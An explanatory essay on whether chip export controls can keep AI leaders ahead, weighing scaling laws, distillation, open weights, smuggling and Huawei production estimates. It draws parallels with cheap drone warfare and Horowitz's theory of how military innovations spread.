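# Reverse diffusion and cheap imitation as a challenge to compute-based AI nonproliferation

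## What are reverse diffusion, cheap mass and compute-based nonproliferation?

Compute-based nonproliferation is the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI by restricting access to advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. The United States has applied it to China since October 2022, and the most ambitious case for it assumes that followers cannot catch a leader who holds the chips. On 28 February 2026 the United States attacked Iran, and Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* that the strikes included a new American drone modelled on an Iranian one, the Shahed-136. The country with the most advanced weapons had copied a cheap one from a much weaker enemy, while its AI policy assumed that a lead in the most advanced inputs is what counts. Washington did not apply that assumption consistently, since in January it had approved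 the sale to China of the H200, an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, as the defence analyst Scharre (2026) points out.

Drones and language models both raise the question of how much a technological lead is worth once others can copy it cheaply, or once large numbers of cheap systems start to do the work of expensive ones. The technologies are different, though, and one copied drone design does not refute a policy about chips.

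### Diffusion, emulation and reverse diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of something new through a group over time. The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the idea to weapons in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, he defines diffusion as an innovation passing through particular channels among the members of a social system, and adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with a few risk-takers first, then the majority, then the stragglers. The definition does not specify the direction in which an innovation spreads.

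Emulation is narrower than diffusion. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff define it as "importing new tools and ways of war through imitation of other military organizations", as quoted in RealClearWorld's *Emulation and Military Change in Russia* (2020). The imitation must be deliberate, and it can extend to organisation and tactics as well as hardware. If two armies buy the same rifle from the same dealer, the rifle has diffused, but neither army has necessarily emulated the other.

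Reverse diffusion here means the spread of a technology or practice from a weaker state to a stronger one. It is not a standard term in military studies, where the nearest established phrase is "emulation of the underdog". Őzkan, a doctoral researcher who studies military effectiveness, takes that phrase from Chavez and Swed, who coined it to describe Russia's adoption of small-drone tactics that Ukraine had used against Russian troops. Őzkan also applies it to the American copy of the Shahed, and considers it relatively rare for a superior power to imitate a weaker one. The term is unrelated to "reverse diffusion" in image-generating models, which is the step that removes noise from a picture. It also differs from reverse engineering, which is one method of copying, although the American drone is an example of both.

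"Weaker" here refers to a state's overall military power. A weaker state can be ahead in one class of weapon, which is usually why others copy it. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026) describes the United States as ahead in fighter jets, tanks and cruise missiles, and Iran, Russia and Ukraine as ahead in low-cost drones. The stronger state can therefore remain stronger overall even when reverse diffusion occurs.

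### Cheap mass

In military language, mass means numbers. For most of history, numbers also made up for poor aim. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets (Horowitz and Schwartz, *Stealth and Scale*, 2024), so an air force sent many bombers to destroy a factory. From the 1970s, the United States bought fewer, more accurate and far more expensive weapons. Rivals found this hard to copy because accuracy required a system of satellites and aircraft to find the target, platforms to carry the weapon, guided munitions to hit it, and people trained to make the parts work together. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight such technologies and found a strong American lead from at least the late 1980s.

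Since then, guidance, sensors and small engines have become cheap. Cheap mass is the use of large numbers of inexpensive, expendable systems for military effect. Horowitz calls it "precise mass" when the systems are also accurate. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) think it will become as regular a feature of war as the machine gun or the tank (*First Ukraine, Now Iran*).

By the paper's figures, a Shahed drone costs around $35,000, and an advanced Patriot interceptor, which might shoot it down, costs about $4 million. A hundred Shaheds therefore cost $3.5 million, less than one Patriot interceptor. In Ukraine, defenders can often stop up to 80 percent of such a barrage. At that rate, twenty drones would still arrive, at a cost to the attacker of $175,000 per hit. The defender can do better with cheaper interceptors, but even the inexpensive American Coyote costs $125,000 a shot.

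A single cheap weapon is slower, easier to shoot down and less destructive than a cruise missile. Horowitz and Schwartz expect cheap systems to complement submarines and stealth aircraft, which can survive by staying hidden. Not every drone counts as cheap mass, because some long-endurance surveillance drones cost millions of dollars and commanders do not treat them as expendable.

### Compute, weights and copying

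The AI side of the question needs its own vocabulary, and a toy model is enough to introduce most of it. Take a formula that guesses the price of a flat from its floor area:

price = w × area + b

The numbers w and b are the model's weights. Training is the search for good values. A computer goes through the records of, say, ten thousand sales and adjusts w and b until the guesses fall close to the real prices. Suppose it settles on $3,000 per square metre for w and $20,000 for b. Inference is using the finished formula. For a flat of 50 square metres, it gives $170,000 after one multiplication and one addition. Training is done once, but inference is repeated for every flat, so a million flats take a million times as much inference computation as one. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, differs mainly in that it has billions of weights and predicts text.

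Compute is the processing power that both jobs use. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") or, more crudely, in chips. Pricing one flat takes two operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip that year, would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Twenty thousand such chips running without pause would take about two months. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) mention an Amazon cluster of that size and estimate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts.

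Running a single copy of a large model takes much less compute than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. Running many copies takes far more. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload, and Nvidia estimated 80 to 90 percent. The exact share will have changed since those 2021 estimates, but developers still train a model once for millions of people to use. A state may therefore have too few chips to build a powerful model, or enough to run one copy but far too few to run a hundred thousand.

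Publishing a model's weights means letting anyone download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it as they like. The weights of the price formula are just two numbers, 3,000 and 20,000, while those of a large model fill a very big file. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight. The publisher cannot take the weights back, and whoever downloads them avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference.

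A company that keeps its weights secret may still sell answers, which rivals can use for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a rival with no sales records could ask the pricing service about two flats. The service values 50 square metres at $170,000 and 100 square metres at $320,000. The extra 50 square metres add $150,000, so w is 3,000, and subtracting 50 × 3,000 from 170,000 gives b as 20,000. The rival has found both numbers with two questions instead of ten thousand sales records. Nobody recovers the weights of a large language model this neatly. The imitator instead collects many answers and trains a separate model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than developing the same capability from scratch, but the quality of the copy is uncertain.

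Scharre writes that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax train on American models in this way, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large-scale attempts that broke their terms of service. He concludes that distillation effectively cancels the American advantage in the most advanced capabilities. The reports alone do not establish this conclusion. They are good evidence that rivals want the outputs, but the number of attempts does not measure how much capability the rivals gained.

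### Why chips became the counterpart of uranium

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, largely by controlling material. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough, because a state also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Uranium ore has to be milled into a powder called yellowcake and then enriched in plants that are expensive and difficult to run. Outsiders can monitor each stage. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track who holds what material, instruments detect radioactivity, and governments restrict exports of the equipment. Enrichment gets particular attention because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The system has sometimes failed, most notably with North Korea, but Sastry and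 colleagues give it some of the credit for a low rate of proliferation since 1945.

They then ask which ingredient of AI could be the equivalent of uranium. The technical ingredients are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which governments are bad at confining. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Compute relies on chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them governable. Large clusters are detectable because they fill warehouse-sized buildings and draw as much power as a town. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable because officials can count them and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies make them. Chip production is even more concentrated than the production of nuclear equipment.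 The dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company.

The analogy is loose in places, as Sastry and colleagues admit. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and is not used up. Chips also emit no radiation, so a port inspector cannot find smuggled ones with a radiation detector. The most damaging difference is that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights, which lets a person with moderate skill in machine learning bypass the compute that training required. Unlike enriched uranium, weights can be copied at no cost and sent over the internet.

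Another difference favours the controls. A single nuclear weapon can change the balance of power, as the Yale Review of International Studies observes, and takes comparatively little skill to use, whereas a single running copy of an AI model changes very little. An intelligence service that wants a model to read every message it intercepts needs chips for each copy, for as long as the copies run, so a shortage of chips can still hurt a state that already has the model. Scharre makes this kind of case for export controls. He expects China's military to have models as capable as America's within months, but he still wants to restrict its chips because he thinks compute will matter to military power as factories did in the industrial age. His argument is more modest than the belief that followers cannot catch up, and could hold even if that belief is false.

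### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of the chip strategy may be making either of two claims. The first is that followers catch up through published weights, distillation or better algorithms, too quickly for a lead in chips to become a lasting lead in capability. The test of this claim is how many months or years followers lag behind the leader. The second is that cheap, widespread capability can matter more than the best capability. Measuring the lag can't settle this claim, which requires evidence about outcomes, such as who won, what it cost, and whether the better system made the difference.

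The first claim can be true without the second, as cyberattacks show. Scharre reports that Anthropic delayed the general release of its model Mythos for fear that attackers would use it, and meanwhile worked with technology companies to find and repair software flaws. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated in April 2026 that cyber capabilities then at the frontier would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. If he is right, every attacker will eventually have a tool as good as Mythos was. But if defenders have by then repaired most of the flaws such a tool would find, the temporary lead in capability will still have been decisive.

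The second claim can also be true without the first. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* describes the TFL-1, a module that costs between $150 and $620 and lets a small Ukrainian drone steer itself through the last moments of an attack after losing contact with its operator. Nobody had to copy a frontier model to build it, and a ban on data-centre chips would not obviously have prevented it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialised military AI that runs on little compute probably needs another form of governance. As its title suggests, the Carnegie piece argues that the democratization of warfare could reverse once large language models fly the drones, and compute would presumably matter more then.

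The two claims also call for different remedies. A government can respond to leakage by guarding weights, obstructing distillation and trying to lengthen its lead, which Scharre hopes to stretch from three months to eighteen. If the problem is cheap mass, a longer lead at the frontier helps rather little, and the money is better spent on interceptors and factories. The American copy of the Shahed mainly supports the claim about cheap mass. The United States already had better missiles than Iran's drone, but it lacked a weapon with a similar range that it could afford to lose by the thousand.

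## What must be true for chip controls to keep leaders ahead?

Advocates of chip controls rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their writings, it needs five premises:

1. Capability depends on compute.
2. Governments can deny compute to others.
3. Capability stays with those who paid for it.
4. The leader's margin lasts.
5. The dangers that matter come from the most capable models.

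If premises 1 and 2 hold, the state that controls the chips has a better model than its rivals. If premises 3 and 4 also hold, it can keep that advantage. Premise 5 explains why the advantage is worth having.

If a premise fails, how much the argument weakens depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish rival great powers from rogue actors such as terrorists. They expect a rival to have powerful AI anyway, so they propose deterring it by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Terrorists are hard to deter, so the only option is to limit their capabilities. Nonproliferation in their scheme is therefore mainly a defence against rogue actors, whereas American chip controls have mainly targeted China.

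### Why more compute has meant more capability

The political scientist Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power. In CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he argued that policymakers were preoccupied with data and algorithms, where China did well, and neglected computing power, which he called "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

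The main evidence for premise 1 comes from scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting how the error fell. For a language model, the error is called the loss, and it measures how badly the model predicts the next word. As training compute C grows, the loss follows roughly a power law:

loss = a × C^(−k)

The constants a and k come from fitting the curve to real models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported a k of about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each tenfold increase therefore removes about 11 percent of the remaining loss. Later work found curves of a different shape, but Sastry and colleagues note that the returns to scale stayed strong.

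A developer can fit such a curve to small, cheap runs and forecast what an expensive run will achieve, which makes the expense easier to justify. But steady progress requires repeatedly multiplying the compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so only rich developers could stay at the frontier.

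Loss is not the same as capability, however. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that models can suddenly start to succeed at a particular task as they grow. Some researchers reply that these jumps are partly due to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer to an arithmetic problem. Either way, a government cannot tell from a smooth loss curve how much compute it takes before a model can help someone design a pathogen.

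The relation between compute and capability also changes over time, because better algorithms get more from the same chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13. At the central rate, a given capability needs about a third as much compute after 14 months. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that more chips let researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. They add that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, either had plenty of compute or had grants from organisations that did. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger as a comparison between developers using similar methods at the same date than as a claim that any particular capability will always need a huge cluster.

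### Withholding chips and keeping models

Sastry and colleagues support premise 2 by arguing that chips are easier to control than information, mainly because so few companies supply them. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips. TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres. Restrictions on any of these companies affect everyone further down the supply chain, and new entrants cannot quickly replace them. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

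Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the broader strategy as keeping the means to build and run the most advanced systems under the physical control of the United States and its partners. Janet Egan of the think tank CNAS (2025) thinks compute is the most effective way for the United States to influence AI worldwide, but that restrictions must be combined with partnerships.

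Chip controls risk pushing the target country to become self-sufficient. Some critics of the 2022 rules expected them to speed up China's chipmaking, while defenders replied that China had been pursuing independence long before they took effect.

Premise 3 gets less attention, perhaps because it once seemed to follow from commercial self-interest. In Kembery's account of that reasoning, if the next model costs billions of dollars to train, publishing its weights would be "financial suicide" for the company that paid, or at least a large gift to competitors. Weights can also be stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues urge developers to secure their weights against rogue actors, but they think security that could withstand a superpower is implausible. By their account, premise 3 may hold against a criminal gang but not against China.

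Sastry and colleagues use the weakness of premise 3 as an argument for controlling compute. They argue that officials can't reliably find stolen or published copies, because these run on few chips, so officials should intervene earlier, while training still requires a large and visible cluster. This works for developers within the regulator's reach, but not when a foreign developer with enough chips trains a strong model and gives it away.

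### How long a lead must last, and against whom

Premise 4 does not have to hold forever. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) summarises Buchanan as arguing that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage because it could restrict chip exports. Leading chips also keep improving, so a country stuck with an old generation falls further behind each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still held in July 2026 that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips. These arguments mostly concern a lead in hardware, but a lead in capability may be shorter if premise 3 fails.

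How long a lead must last depends on the adversary. A lead over a rival power is useful as long as the leader can turn it into something lasting, such as repaired software or better military forces. But against rogue actors, a lead only postpones the problem. If terrorists get a dangerous model three years late, the delay helps only if someone uses those years to build defences.

The same distinction complicates premise 5. Sastry and colleagues consider the amount of compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence as well as capable AI hackers and virologists. Military rivalry is relative, so last year's model loses value when the other side has this year's, but a pathogen is just as deadly whether or not a better model exists. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, because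 everything below it remains dangerous. Gupta and Reddie go further and argue that small, specialised systems can be weapons without coming near the frontier.

### From the October 2022 rules to the H200

ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* recounts that Buchanan belonged to a small White House team that drew policy conclusions from scaling laws early. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above set limits on processing power and on the speed of data exchange between chips. That speed matters because developers spread one training run across thousands of chips. Commerce tightened the rules a year later. By then Nvidia had begun designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in April 2025 Commerce also required a licence to export one of these, the H20.

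The executive order of October 2023 expressed premises 1 and 5 as a number, a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the drafters set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, so they evidently did not think that danger always rises with general capability. One biological model seemed to exceed this lower threshold before any publicly known model had reached the higher one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

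Days earlier, the Biden administration had issued its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect refusal. Each country in between, such as India and Switzerland, received a basic quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027 and could apply for more. The stated aim was to keep this middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, so the rule in effect adopted premise 4.

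The framework also tried to enforce premise 3 by extending export controls to model weights, but it exempted weights that a developer had published. Officials judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a better model was already free to download. Every stronger open release would therefore have shrunk the set of controlled models. CSIS warned that the exemption gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open models, of which China was the most prolific supplier.

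In May 2025, soon after the administration that wrote the framework left office, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie point out that the department did not address the misuse the rule was supposed to prevent. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for a share of the revenue. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, opposes the decision and describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China.

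Since then, the US has moved both to restrict chip exports and to allow them. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether a loophole had existed. On 16 November, the department moved to restrict rented computing with a rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies, and that takes effect after 90 days (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had spent recent months pressing his staff to approve H200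 sales faster. Later in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

Few H200s had reached China by the summer. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). One reason was that Beijing was approving imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first such deliveries in August and added that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing had also restricted the H20 after Washington released it in July 2025. China's shortage of American chips is therefore partly its own choice, so it is hard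 to treat as a clean test of premise 2.

### Who has the chips

The American lead in hardware is large on every available measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a falling share, though this leaves out smuggled chips. The controls are not the only cause of the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American firms even without the controls.

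Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first method adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents" (one is the computing power of a single H100), and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The first gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

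Most of that uncertainty comes from guessing what share of smuggling is detected, which could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80. In the median estimate, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, so enforcement has failed to stop a lot of smuggling. But they are only about 3 percent of the world's stock. Adding them to the ownership figure would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 8, which weakens premise 2 but does not refute it. The 8 percent excludes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

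China's own production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Huawei chip does much less, so Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained South Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts to run out during 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes that year, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

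Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, largely because the controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei's chips are still useful for running models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Its next chip may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar, assuming a price of about $20,000. China's main problem is making enough chips.

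The American share of 72 percent is about seven times China's 10 percent, so China is a little under three doublings behind. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. As a rough estimate, if China's supply grew at that pace, it would reach today's American level in about 26 months. If better algorithms also doubled efficiency every 8.4 months and both countries had them, effective compute would double about every 4.3 months, and China would reach that level in roughly a year.

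This assumes that each country uses the same fraction of its chips for its best model and that developers don't copy each other. If China's chip supply grows more slowly, as the forecast for Huawei suggests, the lag should lengthen. But Scharre estimates that the actual American lead is about three months. If he is right, Chinese developers are either using their chips unusually well or acquiring capabilities that others paid to develop.

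### An early list of ways around "Big Compute"

Kembery anticipated much of this in a Cambridge master's dissertation, written in July 2024 and released that December. He used the term "Big Compute" for the belief that dangerous models will be expensive, easy to spot and owned by only a few actors. He accepted that good evidence supported this belief, but argued that small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models could undermine it.

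Small models threaten premises 1 and 5. Kembery extrapolated existing trends and estimated that by 2029, training a model as good as the best of 2024 might cost about as much as a family car. It is too early to check that date, but models have shrunk as he expected. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion weights that performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger. But a small model that matches a large one on some benchmarks can still fall short on others and on unfamiliar work.

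Kembery used "hidden models" to mean models that escape official notice because they fall below a reporting threshold, their developer fails to report them, or they are in another jurisdiction. The American threshold he had in mind ended when the 2023 order was revoked, so developers no longer need to evade it. Location did matter, but more for chips than for models, as Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not import.

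Augmentation means improving a finished model cheaply, such as with better prompts or a little extra training. Kembery cites work in which these techniques improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1 percent of the cost. He also mentions distillation, which Amodei now describes as a way for China to partly evade the chip controls.

Decentralised training, which would spread the work over many scattered machines, has weakened chip controls the least so far. In 2024, Kembery found only 85 Nvidia A100 chips on offer at Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Ownership has since become more concentrated, with five American companies holding 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

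Open weights are the most direct threat to premise 3, because the developer who paid for the capability gives it away. Kembery thought someone might publish a frontier-leading model as early as 2024. By July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a proposal Amodei opposed. Commercial self-interest cannot be relied on to keep weights secret, because Meta and several Chinese developers have already published expensive models, though doing so may still be bad business for a company that depends on selling access.

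## When does a military innovation spread, and who gains from it?

Premises 3 and 4 of the chip strategy are that capability stays with those who paid for it and that the leader's margin lasts. Both are predictions about diffusion, which political scientists have long studied in weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, at first expected states to copy each other's military technology quickly, in which case few leads would last. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that the speed of diffusion depends on how much an innovation costs and how much a military must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

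### Money and the ability to change

The theory covers major military innovations, by which Horowitz means large changes in how leading militaries fight, not just new devices. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The innovation came when the American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the fall of France in 1940 as another example. Britain and France also had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had found a far more effective way to combine them.

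An innovation starts to spread at its "demonstration point", when the first user's actions make its potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt or counter the innovation, or adjust their alliances.

Financial intensity is what the innovation costs to acquire. It depends mostly on the price of each unit, but also on whether civilian industry uses the same technology. Railways let 19th-century armies mass troops much faster, yet no country could easily keep an advantage in them, because businesses' demand for shipping soon led to dense networks across much of the world. Stealth technology has no civilian market, so a state that wants it must pay for the development itself, and few have managed to copy it.

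Organisational capital is a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Nobody can observe it directly, so Horowitz uses three indicators. One is critical task focus, or how broadly an organisation defines its job, which he assesses from militaries' internal documents. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he cites the US Army in Vietnam, which confused its purpose with one method, overwhelming firepower. It judged progress by counting enemy dead and found it hard to adopt counterinsurgency methods. The US Marine Corps defines its objectives more broadly, so it should find change easier.

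The second indicator, experimentation, is how much effort a military puts into trying out disruptive ideas, which he estimates from budgets. The third is organisational age, measured as the time since the last regime change or defeat in a major war. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's reasoning that as an organisation ages, more of its members gain the power to block changes that would devalue their expertise, and that losing a war can take that power away.

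Horowitz infers how much change an innovation requires from the organisational capital of the first state to master it. A state should then succeed in adopting the innovation only if two conditions hold:

money the state can raise > financial intensity of the innovation

organisational capital of the state > organisational change the innovation requires

Because these are separate conditions, extra money does not make up for a rigid organization. The Royal Navy could afford carriers, but its commitment to the battleship kept it from understanding their purpose.

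Both the measures and the outcome have weaknesses. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that an old organisation may have survived because it adapts well. It also warns of circular reasoning, in which a state's success is taken as proof that it had the organisational capital. Horowitz tries to avoid this by measuring capacity just before the innovation appears. The theory also treats adoption as yes-or-no, which is a more serious problem for the study of cheap weapons. As the review points out, the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, but we can infer little about their relative power from that.

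### Who gains from each kind of innovation

An innovation that demands more money or more reorganisation spreads more slowly. Expensive innovations tend to strengthen states that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. The harder the reorganisation, the longer the first adopter keeps its advantage, but the likelier it is that an established power will fail to adopt at all. Together these rules give four combinations:

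| Cost | Organisational change | How fast it spreads | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest, with very few adopters | Rich states that can also reorganise, often for a long time |
| High | Low | Slowly, then faster if costs fall | Rich states, including the existing leaders |
| Low | High | Unevenly, since many can pay but few can reorganise | Young and flexible organisations, often at the leaders' expense |
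| Low | Low | Fastest | Challengers, though no adopter stays ahead for long |

Carrier warfare demanded a great deal of both. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt it and failed. By 2018 China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to master them. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the 2010 book, reports that most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a lower cost. A lead that nobody can copy may therefore lose value as others learn to counter it. The result also depends on Horowitz's strict definition of success, by which France has not fully adopted carrier warfare even though it operates the Charles de Gaulle, a carrier somewhat smaller than the American ones.

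Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganisation, because even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. They spread slowly and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built them chose American protection instead. Acquiring them became cheaper as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. A poorer state could also invest gradually over many years and still end up with a weapon that mattered.

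Battlefleet warfare falls in the middle on both measures. Its symbol was HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that carried only big guns and made earlier battleships obsolete. Britain had more of those earlier ships than any other country, so it lost part of its lead by introducing the innovation. Germany started well behind but gained ground because it had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

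Suicide terrorism was cheap but organisationally demanding. Horowitz, who treats terrorist groups as small militaries, cites an estimate of $150 for the materials of one attack. But to adopt the tactic, a group had to change how it recruited and trained people and accept the loss of members. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, despite their experience and success. Hamas and Al Qaeda, which were younger, adopted it after learning from Hezbollah.

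To test this more widely, Horowitz analysed 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. His simplest model relates a group's organisational age to the probability p that it adopted the tactic:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age

For a group aged 10, the right-hand side is −1.067, a probability of about 26 percent. For a group aged 30, it is −2.387, or about 8 percent. When Horowitz separated religious from non-religious groups, the decline was steep only among the religious ones. Their probability of adoption was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and under 1 percent by year 51. Among non-religious groups it never exceeded 7.5 percent, and age had no statistically significant effect. He suggests that religious networks carried the practical knowledge, so young groups outside them were flexible enough to adopt the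 tactic but had less chance to learn it.

None of the four cases is both cheap and organisationally easy to adopt, so the last row of the table is inferred from the theory rather than from a historical case. Cheap drones probably belong in that row.

### Were the others unable, or uninterested?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli call Horowitz's book a cornerstone of research on how military technology spreads, but they reject its statistical evidence on terrorism. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), they reworked his analysis and concluded that the terrorism case does not support his theory.

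Horowitz calculated each group's age as 2006 minus its founding year, even if the group no longer existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year counted as 23 years old. Age measured this way is a poor guide to how bureaucratic a group became. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or they may have formed intending to use it. Horowitz replied that the founding date mattered because groups formed before the tactic's debut in the early 1980s had old habits to overcome. He also reran the analysis without groups that had disappeared before 1987. But Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that neither this argument nor the new analysis separates flexibility from intention.

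They also propose size as a better measure of rigidity than age. In their analysis, larger size either made no difference or made adoption more likely, contrary to what they think the theory implies. Horowitz answered that their size categories were too broad, because one covered groups of 100 to 1,000 members. The objection about size is weaker than the one about founding dates, because it is unclear how either side should measure the flexibility of a secret organisation.

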